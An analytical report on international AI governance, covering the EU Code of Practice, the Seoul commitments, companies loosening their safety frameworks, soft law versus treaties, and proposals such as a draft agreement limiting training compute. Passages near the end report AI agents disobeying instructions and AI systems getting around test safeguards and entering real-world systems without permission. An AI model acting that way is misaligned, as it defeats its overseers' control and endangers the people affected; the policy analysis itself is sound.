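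This recital creates no duties, but it helps explain what the act means by systemic risk. Signatories to the Code of Practice have to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three correspond closely to risks in the Hiroshima list.

The Seoul commitments' influence on the Code is less certain. Both ask companies to write a safety framework, set levels of risk in advance and decide what to do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a US non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, quotes the Code's Measure 4.1, which requires companies to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks with thresholds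 in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and the Code's drafters also drew on industry practice, so they could have arrived at the same design without the summit.

The Code gives these ideas legal weight. The European think tank interface (2025) points out that the Code matters because it is linked to enforceable law, unlike the Seoul and Hiroshima texts. A company that signs the Code must send its safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office, and one that breaks the underlying AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments but declined to sign the Code, so it must show that it complies with the act in another way.

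### California, South Korea and Japan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to turning the Seoul commitments into law. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

The statute mentions neither the Seoul commitments nor the Hiroshima code. The legislature did find that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The summit may therefore have helped by making frameworks a common practice that legislators could require. California legislators already had the idea, since an earlier state bill, SB 1047, had proposed mandatory safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the summit. The governor vetoed that bill in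 September 2024.

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. The act requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life cycle, much as companies had promised in Seoul, but not to name a level of risk at which they would stop. Korean legislators had also been debating AI bills for years before the summit, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the summit influenced them.

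Japan led the G7 when the group launched the Hiroshima process, but Japan's 2025 AI act imposes no penalties on companies that ignore the resulting code. The act instructs the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms, so officials can include the code in their guidance without making it compulsory.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

Technical standards could bring the forums' principles into companies' daily work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, an organisation decides which of its AI activities to cover, sets objectives, and assesses the risks and the effects on people. It then chooses controls from a list, explains any omissions, and regularly checks whether the controls work. Certification to the standard does not show that a particular model is safe.

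The standard has little direct connection to the G7 or the summits. Its text was almost final when the G7 published the Hiroshima code, and the Seoul summit took place five months after the standard came out. It shares some vocabulary with the OECD, however. ISO/IEC 22989, which supplies its terminology, defines an AI system as working towards "a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase that also appears in the OECD's 2019 definition.

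European standards follow the AI Act more closely. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

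JTC 21 decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for the act's rules on quality management. The international standard is built around an organisation's own objectives, while the act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee therefore wrote a separate standard, prEN 18286, which in October 2025 became the first standard written for the act to go out for public comment. CEN and CENELEC approved their first standard for the act in 2026, well after the Commission's original target of 2025. The delay was one reason EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

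JTC 21 works from the AI Act, so texts from the forums reach it mainly through the act, as the OECD definition did. Its main programme covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, whereas the Hiroshima and Seoul texts cover the most advanced models. For those models, the Code of Practice is an interim measure until European standards exist. The Future of Life Institute expects those standards in August 2027 at the earliest.

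### How many companies kept the Seoul promise

The 20 Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The table shows their progress, based on METR's December 2025 review and, for revisions, a study by Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford.

| Step | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework on severe risks | 12 |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
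| Described when they would halt a release | 9 |
| Described when they would halt development | 8 |
| Later published at least one revised version | 7 |
| Loosened at least one commitment in a revision | 7 |

Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also notes that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung's framework covers on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight companies, including the three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise.

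Mistral AI and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Mistral has signed the EU Code, so if one of its models counts as posing systemic risk, it may have to give the AI Office a framework that the public cannot read.

#### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed study of the texts. It scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may" scores lower than "we will".

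The median score was 18%, with Cohere lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting one another's commitments. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

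In 2026, seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute graded frameworks under the same four headings. The two sets of results are similar for the five companies that appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI's score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

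The reviewers' agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they judged similar documents under the same headings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received an F for its framework, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

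Scores for documents don't show whether companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, but no outside body has confirmed this for all the signatories.

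*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on public evidence that they kept pledges they signed in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53% and the best was 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, took the top six places. The researchers suspect that the earliest signatories did better because their business already fitted the pledges.

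### Seven companies loosened their frameworks

The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they explain why. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined 12 revisions of frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, and recorded whether the company had strengthened, weakened, moved or removed each commitment.

Companies made 306 significant changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these are included, just under half of all the changes loosened commitments. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, weakened 11 commitments and added 57.

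Google DeepMind loosened one of its thresholds for extra safeguards. It had planned these safeguards for a model capable of "substantially accelerating" AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version of the policy dropped the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Under the old text, an outsider who learned that research was moving twice as fast could argue that the model had reached the threshold. The new text gives no figure to support that argument.

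Zhu also checked whether readers could learn what had changed from the material companies published with each revision. Eight revisions came with an explanation, but these explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes. Even if a general reference to the type of change counts as identifying it, 30% were missing. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which appears to break the condition agreed in Seoul.

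One weakness of these figures is that AI models did much of the coding, and the only human check came from Zhu, who had also written the rules. The models agreed well on whether companies had weakened commitments, but less well on whether they had announced the changes.

#### Promises to stop

Companies have retreated most from their promise to hold back a model that safeguards cannot make safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026 and published a long explanation. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) finds that OpenAI's framework lets its chief executive release models with more dangerous abilities, especially if rivals have done so.

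Companies have a reasonable case for flexibility, since a developer that stops alone may lose business to a less careful rival, and early thresholds may measure the wrong thing. But the Seoul text made no exception for what competitors do. If every company may lower its safeguards when another does, one careless developer can weaken the whole industry's standards.

AI companies still show some restraint. Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model from general release is consistent with the Seoul commitments, but the commitments may not be the reason for it, because the company had its own policy before the summit and an obvious commercial interest in avoiding a disaster.

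Binding law has not made revisions easier to follow so far. California's law requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. In the three revisions that Zhu dates to before the law took effect, 60% of changes were not clearly identified, compared with 67% in the five after. The sample is too small to show that the law made things worse. Companies can meet the legal requirement without listing every change, so Zhu proposes requiring them to provide such a list.

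### What governments delivered

Governments made fewer precise promises at the summits than companies did. The table lists some promises that can be checked and their results by December 2026.

| Promise | Summit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific report on frontier AI | Bletchley Park | Two full editions and two shorter updates |
| An international network of AI institutes | Seoul | Founded in November 2024; three joint exercises and a testing guide |
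| Compatible technical work between institutes | Seoul | Partly delivered: eight agreed principles and five open questions |
| Shared information about models, and monitoring of incidents | Seoul | Joint British and American reports on two models; no incident system among the Network's published work |
| Proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Seoul | No shared thresholds adopted and no new deadline |

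Governments mostly kept promises that scientists and officials could carry out without new laws. They failed to keep the one promise that might have limited what companies could release, which was to set shared thresholds for AI risk. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* had called these thresholds "red lines".

Support can also fade quickly. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026, weeks after the OECD updated the Hiroshima reporting framework, G7 leaders adopted texts in France that did not mention the Hiroshima process.

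### Would it have happened anyway?

Sceptics argue that these agreements only record what companies already planned to do. When the Seoul commitments came out, the British cybersecurity firm NCC Group said in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development* that they matched the "current practices of most frontier AI companies". This was largely true of the leading developers, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published frameworks before the summit opened.

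Nine other companies published their first framework after Seoul, and the dates suggest that the deadline mattered. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. xAI released a draft on 10 February, the day the summit opened. No law then required a public framework, so the promise is the most likely reason for the timing, though some of these companies may have expected the EU's rules. Eight of the 20 signatories did not keep the promise, which also weakens the sceptics' view that it merely recorded existing plans, because all 20 could then have kept it easily.

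The sceptics have a stronger case on where the ideas came from. The Hiroshima code's list of risks closely follows the pledges that the White House obtained from seven American companies in July 2023, which already mentioned models that could copy themselves. Those companies therefore helped shape wording that the G7 adopted three months later and the EU then used in its AI Act. But the act also applies to developers that never made the pledges, such as Mistral, and to Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

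## Is agreement in existing forums easier than a treaty?

Governments can usually agree faster in an existing forum than by negotiating a treaty. The advantage is greatest for agreements that every government gains by keeping, such as a common method of testing AI models. It is much smaller for limits on what developers may build, because a government could gain by secretly breaking them, and no existing forum has AI inspectors to find out. A treaty does not solve that problem just by being binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves its parties wide freedom, whereas the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is strict and has changed what companies make.

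### The argument for existing forums

The claim that existing forums are more feasible than a treaty rests on five premises:

1. Soft law needs no ratification, so governments can endorse it without waiting for their parliaments.
2. Governments can revise it quickly as the technology changes.
3. Existing forums already have technical staff.
4. Reluctant states can take part, because the text lets them decide how much to do.
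5. Nobody has to verify compliance, so governments avoid a dispute over inspections.

The clearest difference is that a treaty usually has to be ratified. Forty-two governments endorsed the OECD principles on the day of their adoption, after about a year of work. The Council of Europe's convention had only two known ratifications more than two years after it opened for signature. In the United States, a treaty normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. But if a government can join an agreement without a vote in parliament, it can leave the same way. American negotiators paused the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain three months after the two governments published it.

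The OECD can also revise its texts quickly. It replaced its reporting questionnaire after 15 months, and its Council changed the definition of an AI system without seeking approval from any parliament. But treaties are not always slower to revise, since governments can include a fast amendment procedure in them.

The OECD and the AI institutes already have staff, but the summits have no secretariat. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, according to the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Existing staff could serve a treaty just as well as a voluntary scheme.

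Room for reluctant states tends to come at the expense of content, as it did in the New Delhi declaration.

The premise about verification is the weakest. Nobody needs to inspect a government to see whether it has adopted the OECD's definition of AI, since anyone can read its laws. It is harder to check whether a government has kept a promise to stop training more powerful models. Existing forums have mostly chosen aims that don't require verification, so their record is little evidence of how they would handle aims that do.

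Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that soft law is easier to sign. An agreement's effectiveness depends on how many governments join, how much it demands of them and whether they comply. Removing ratification and inspections makes joining easier, but it can also lead governments to promise less and break their promises more often.

### What makes law hard or soft

Political scientists have studied this trade-off in many fields besides AI. An influential article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000), describes hard law as legally binding, precise and backed by a third party, such as a court, that can interpret or apply it. Law becomes softer when states relax any of these three features. This meaning of "soft" is wider than the usual "not legally binding", so a binding treaty can be fairly soft if it is vague and has no court.

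Hard law makes promises more credible. A state that breaks a precise legal obligation cannot easily claim that it read the text differently, and other states can take the breach to whatever body the treaty provides. Abbott and Snidal argue that states nevertheless often prefer softer agreements, because they are easier to negotiate, leave states more freedom to decide for themselves, and help states with different interests to compromise. Softer agreements also suit subjects where nobody yet knows the right rule.

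If governments had written test scores into a treaty in 2024, using the benchmarks in the Network's pilot, they would have chosen tests that the institutes already considered too easy for strong models. A general promise to evaluate models properly would still make sense two years later. A treaty would also seriously limit states' freedom, because governments see frontier AI as a source of military and economic power.

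States can also combine legal obligation, precision and outside checking in different ways. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary but fairly precise, and outside auditors check compliance. The Council of Europe's convention is binding, but its duties are general and it has no court. The choice between an existing forum and a treaty is therefore mainly about legal obligation, and governments still have to decide how precise the text should be and who should check compliance.

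### A payoff example

Some promises are much easier to keep than others, as two small games can show. In each cell, the first number is the benefit to government A and the second is the benefit to government B. The numbers are invented.

In the first game, each government has its own method of testing AI models. Method X is A's and method Y is B's.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
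| **A uses Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Suppose governments A and B are choosing between testing methods X and Y. If they choose different methods, they cannot compare results and companies have to go through two sets of tests, so each government gets a benefit of only 1. If they agree on X, B would have preferred Y, but switching to Y alone would cut its benefit from 3 to 1. A has no reason to switch either. The agreement therefore needs no outside enforcement, and a published guide is enough to record it.

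The governments may still argue about which method to use, because the one whose method is chosen gets the higher payoff of 4. The United States had that advantage when the Network based much of its 2026 guide on an American draft.

In the second game, the governments consider slowing the development of frontier AI. Each can slow its companies down or let them race ahead.

| | B slows | B races |
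|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. A joint declaration in favour of slowing would not change these payoffs.

Inspections and penalties can change them. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors detect a secret project, and *F* the penalty that follows. A government that races can now expect to lose *pF*. Racing gives it 4 − *pF* if the other government slows and 2 − *pF* if the other races, while slowing still gives it 3 or 1. Slowing is the better choice in both cases if:

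*pF* > 1

Inspectors would have to detect more than half of all secret projects if the penalty were 2, and more than a fifth if it were 5. Even an enormous penalty has no effect if there is no chance of detection. Each government could also threaten to resume racing if the other cheats, but it would first have to discover the cheating.

These results depend on what leaders believe about the technology. Suppose A concludes that racing alone is dangerous for A itself, because it might lose control of what it builds, and now values that outcome at 2 instead of 4. If B slows, A's best choice is to slow too, since 3 is better than 2. But A would still race if it expected B to race. If B reasons the same way, each government would slow if it were confident that the other would. Inspections would provide that confidence, and heavy penalties would matter less. Much of the debate over an AI treaty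 is about which of these two situations governments are in.

Soft law suits aims that resemble choosing a common test method, such as shared definitions, evaluation practices and questionnaires for companies. Alerts about serious incidents are a mixed case, because every government wants to receive them but may prefer to hide its own incidents. Limits on training or releasing the most powerful models need verification whether or not governments put them in a treaty.

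### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the main example of governments choosing a treaty, and it took about five years to produce. The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to examine whether a treaty was feasible. A successor committee drafted and negotiated the text from 2022, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it in May 2024. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States.

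The governments reached agreement partly by limiting what the convention covers. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only if testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a powerful model in its own laboratory would often be doing research and development, so the convention would have little bearing on whether the training should continue.

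Governments also kept the choice of how to regulate private companies. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, considered this freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system crucial for putting the convention into practice, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk.

Ten of the convention's 21 signatories signed on the day it opened, 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Fifteen of the 21 are Council of Europe member states. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed separately from the EU.

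Ratification has been slower. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The EU ratified in May 2026, 20 months after signing, even though already having the AI Act put it in an unusually good position to do so. Bosnia and Herzegovina took less than 11 months. The convention needs three more ratifications. The United States signed under Joe Biden, and Donald Trump's opposition to international regulation makes ratification unlikely while he is in office.

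The convention therefore has the slow procedure of a treaty and much of the looseness of soft law. Unlike a declaration, however, once in force it will legally require parties to provide remedies, including a way for people to complain to an authority if an AI system significantly affects their rights. The Conference of the Parties will also provide the regular follow-up that the summits lack.

### The UN route

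The United Nations is the most inclusive existing forum, yet governments there took about eight months to settle the rules for a discussion. This suggests that the main advantage of existing forums is not that they already exist. Talks on the mandate for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel began in January 2025. A draft of 24 June added an explicit limit to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), and the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August.

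The Dialogue's mandate is narrow. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows it to meet for up to two days a year, alongside other UN conferences. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. Governments do not negotiate its wording, so it does not commit them to anything. The secretary-general has to support both bodies from existing resources. The mandate excludes military AI, so the Dialogue cannot take up autonomous weapons or AI's role in nuclear decisions.

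The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives higher figures of nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants.

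The Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI can help development, provided that governments weigh its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit.
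- Everyone must respect human rights, and especially protect children, at every stage of AI development and use.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four themes is about limiting powerful models. The agreement on human rights may also be weaker than it looks. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the G77 (a large group of developing countries) and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly cited human rights law. The analysis also found very little in the statements about a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. It identified access to the technology as the theme most likely to produce commitments.

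This is what the theory would predict. Countries gain from help with computing and training whatever the others do, but they disagree about restrictions. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that including everyone gives the UN process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

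The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its Co-Chairs have a more ambitious task, because the General Assembly has told them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priority areas. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also reconsider the mandates of the Dialogue and the panel. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, expects no material change in the short run. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he described the review, in 2027 or 2028, as the chance to give both bodies "more teeth". Any role beyond discussion would depend on convincing the US government, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

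Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the UN take a more modest role, detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Countries would then not each have to pay to build their own monitoring system, and this role would suit a voluntary forum better than limiting AI development would.

#### The scientific panel

The panel has been able to say more than the Dialogue because its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They include two Americans and two Chinese, the most the rules allow from any country. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

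In their preliminary report of July 2026, the members warn that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. They find no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that some have already disobeyed. Their finding most relevant to soft law is that governments and companies already use dozens of instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI systems, but these are fragmented and their real-world effects are rarely measured. The members also describe the institutions that would assess AI independently as "embryonic".

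The panel's mandate rules out prescribing policies, so it does not choose between voluntary and binding rules, although supporters of either can cite its findings. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of a treaty that worked, and it undermines several assumptions behind the case for using existing forums. In the 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments began formal talks in December 1986 and adopted the protocol in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989. Every UN member state has since ratified it, and countries have ended production and use of about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

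The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs within about a decade. Governments could check compliance because the text named the chemicals, percentages and dates. Parties report production and trade figures every year, and scientists can check those reports independently by measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists detected unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply.

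Negotiators made the treaty easy to revise. The parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a vote that binds them all, without ratifying the change, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, so the parties have regular evidence to act on.

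Reluctant states also had reasons to join. Developing countries received ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs. Parties restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which reduced the benefit of racing in the second game. A country that stayed out to sell CFCs would lose many of its customers, and would lose more as other countries joined.

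The Montreal Protocol benefited from some conditions that AI negotiators could not easily reproduce. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could develop and sell substitutes. Few companies build frontier AI models either, but no substitute gives a government the same military and economic advantages. Unlike CFC emissions, a secret training run also leaves no trace in the atmosphere. The closest equivalent to the protocol's trade restrictions would be controls on advanced AI chips, which have a concentrated supply chain.

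### The case for binding rules

Calls for stronger international control multiplied in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) office. Its 22 signatories represented 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the European Commission. They noted that AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and they made three demands:

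1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

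The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites under binding agreements that states have accepted. An AI institution with similar powers would need the same kind of consent, at least from the countries where frontier developers work.

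The appeal itself is soft law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the appeal creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and that Britain, China, France and the United States had not signed it at launch. Of the six countries whose companies signed the original Seoul commitments, only Canada and the United Arab Emirates joined the appeal. The next day at the UN, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

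The two initiators were also flexible about where the work should happen. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred a body within the UN but did not want people to reject it just because it was in the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* attributes these remarks to interviews with Politico. The two leaders were therefore asking existing forums to prepare a stronger institution.

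At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, with independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reported. He did not specify whether the framework should be a treaty. He had already expressed support for an IAEA for AI three years earlier, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also contains a draft treaty with provisions adapted from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

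#### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

The most detailed of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Both would sit on an executive council, which could admit other powerful states later. The main provisions are:

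- **Training limits.** The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free of controls.
- **Chips.** Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
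- **Research.** Parties would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would defeat the monitoring. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could report violations.
- **Enforcement.** Members would restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement. They could impose sanctions on violators and, if those failed, take stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project.

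The ban would start at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much computing power as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The research ban is the provision most likely to offend scientists, and Scher and colleagues accept that such bans are normally a bad idea. They defend this one because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁴. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers.

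Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and some of the monitoring powers could help authoritarian governments. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter controls as governments become more willing.

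#### Do voluntary texts fail when the stakes are highest?

Advocates of binding rules argue that companies keep voluntary promises only until those promises conflict with their interests. The Seoul commitments support this view, since most signatories published safety frameworks but several of the leading developers later weakened their promises to stop if risks became too high. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that almost daily incidents show that the companies "cannot be trusted to self-regulate". In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he calls for licensing, criminal liability for executives, a halt to developing AI that can improve itself, and the exclusion of companies that fail basic safety requirements.

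Scher and colleagues make the same argument about governments. If countries declared their AI chips voluntarily, some would refuse, and those that took part would still distrust each other. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. In the second game, this is the case where the chance of detection is close to zero.

They also object to technical standards. A standards body can spread a safety method only if one exists, and they argue that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI reliably follow human values. If they are right, countries could adopt identical safety standards and all be unsafe. This objection applies to future systems, and current standards can still be useful for testing whether a model can help someone write attack code or build a weapon.

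Voluntary texts may hinder binding ones. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that scholars have focused on how the two replace or support each other and neglected how they can work against each other. For example, a government that wants to avoid limits on its companies could point to their voluntary commitments as proof that a treaty is unnecessary.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, criticised the Finnish and Norwegian appeal because negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to punish executives and companies. Aguirre also addresses his demands to individual countries, so national law is an option alongside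 soft law and a treaty. National law can be binding and relatively quick, but a government acting alone can do little about a model that a foreign company trains abroad, apart from keeping it out of its own market.

Treaties can also fail when the stakes are high. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. A treaty cannot force a determined state to stay, but it can add inspections, which give the other parties earlier warning, and an agreed basis for penalties. The advocates' claim therefore holds best for treaties with strong verification. A treaty as loose as the Council of Europe's would do little to show whether China or the United States was hiding chips.

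The disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, as well as about law. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that even this risk is unacceptable. A leader who agreed would see little benefit in winning the AI race and might accept intrusive inspections. Trump and Xi have both rejected a slowdown, which suggests that they either consider the danger smaller or expect to manage it while competing. Clearer evidence of danger might change the prospects for a treaty more than better drafting would.

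### Easier to sign or more effective?

The table compares four agreements that differ in how binding, precise and verifiable they are.

| Agreement | Legal force | What it specifies | Who checks | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | Not binding | General principles | A committee of government delegates | Adopted after about a year; 47 adherents |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force | General duties; parties choose the means | A conference of the parties | Adopted after about five years; two known ratifications |
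| Montreal Protocol | Binding | Named chemicals, percentages and dates | Annual reports, atmospheric measurements and a committee on compliance | In force about two years after formal talks began; universal membership |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Would be binding | Limits on computing operations and chips | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | No negotiations |

The OECD's text was the easiest of the AI agreements to sign, and it has been effective at providing a common definition. Legislators in several places have adopted its definition of an AI system, so companies face fewer conflicting definitions. The OECD did not design its principles to stop anyone from releasing a model, and they have not done so.

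The Council of Europe's convention was much harder to conclude than the OECD's principles, and it would probably limit frontier development no more than they do. Its supporters can still value it for protecting individual rights. But governments that spent several years negotiating and ratifying such general duties did much of the work of a treaty without getting its main advantage.

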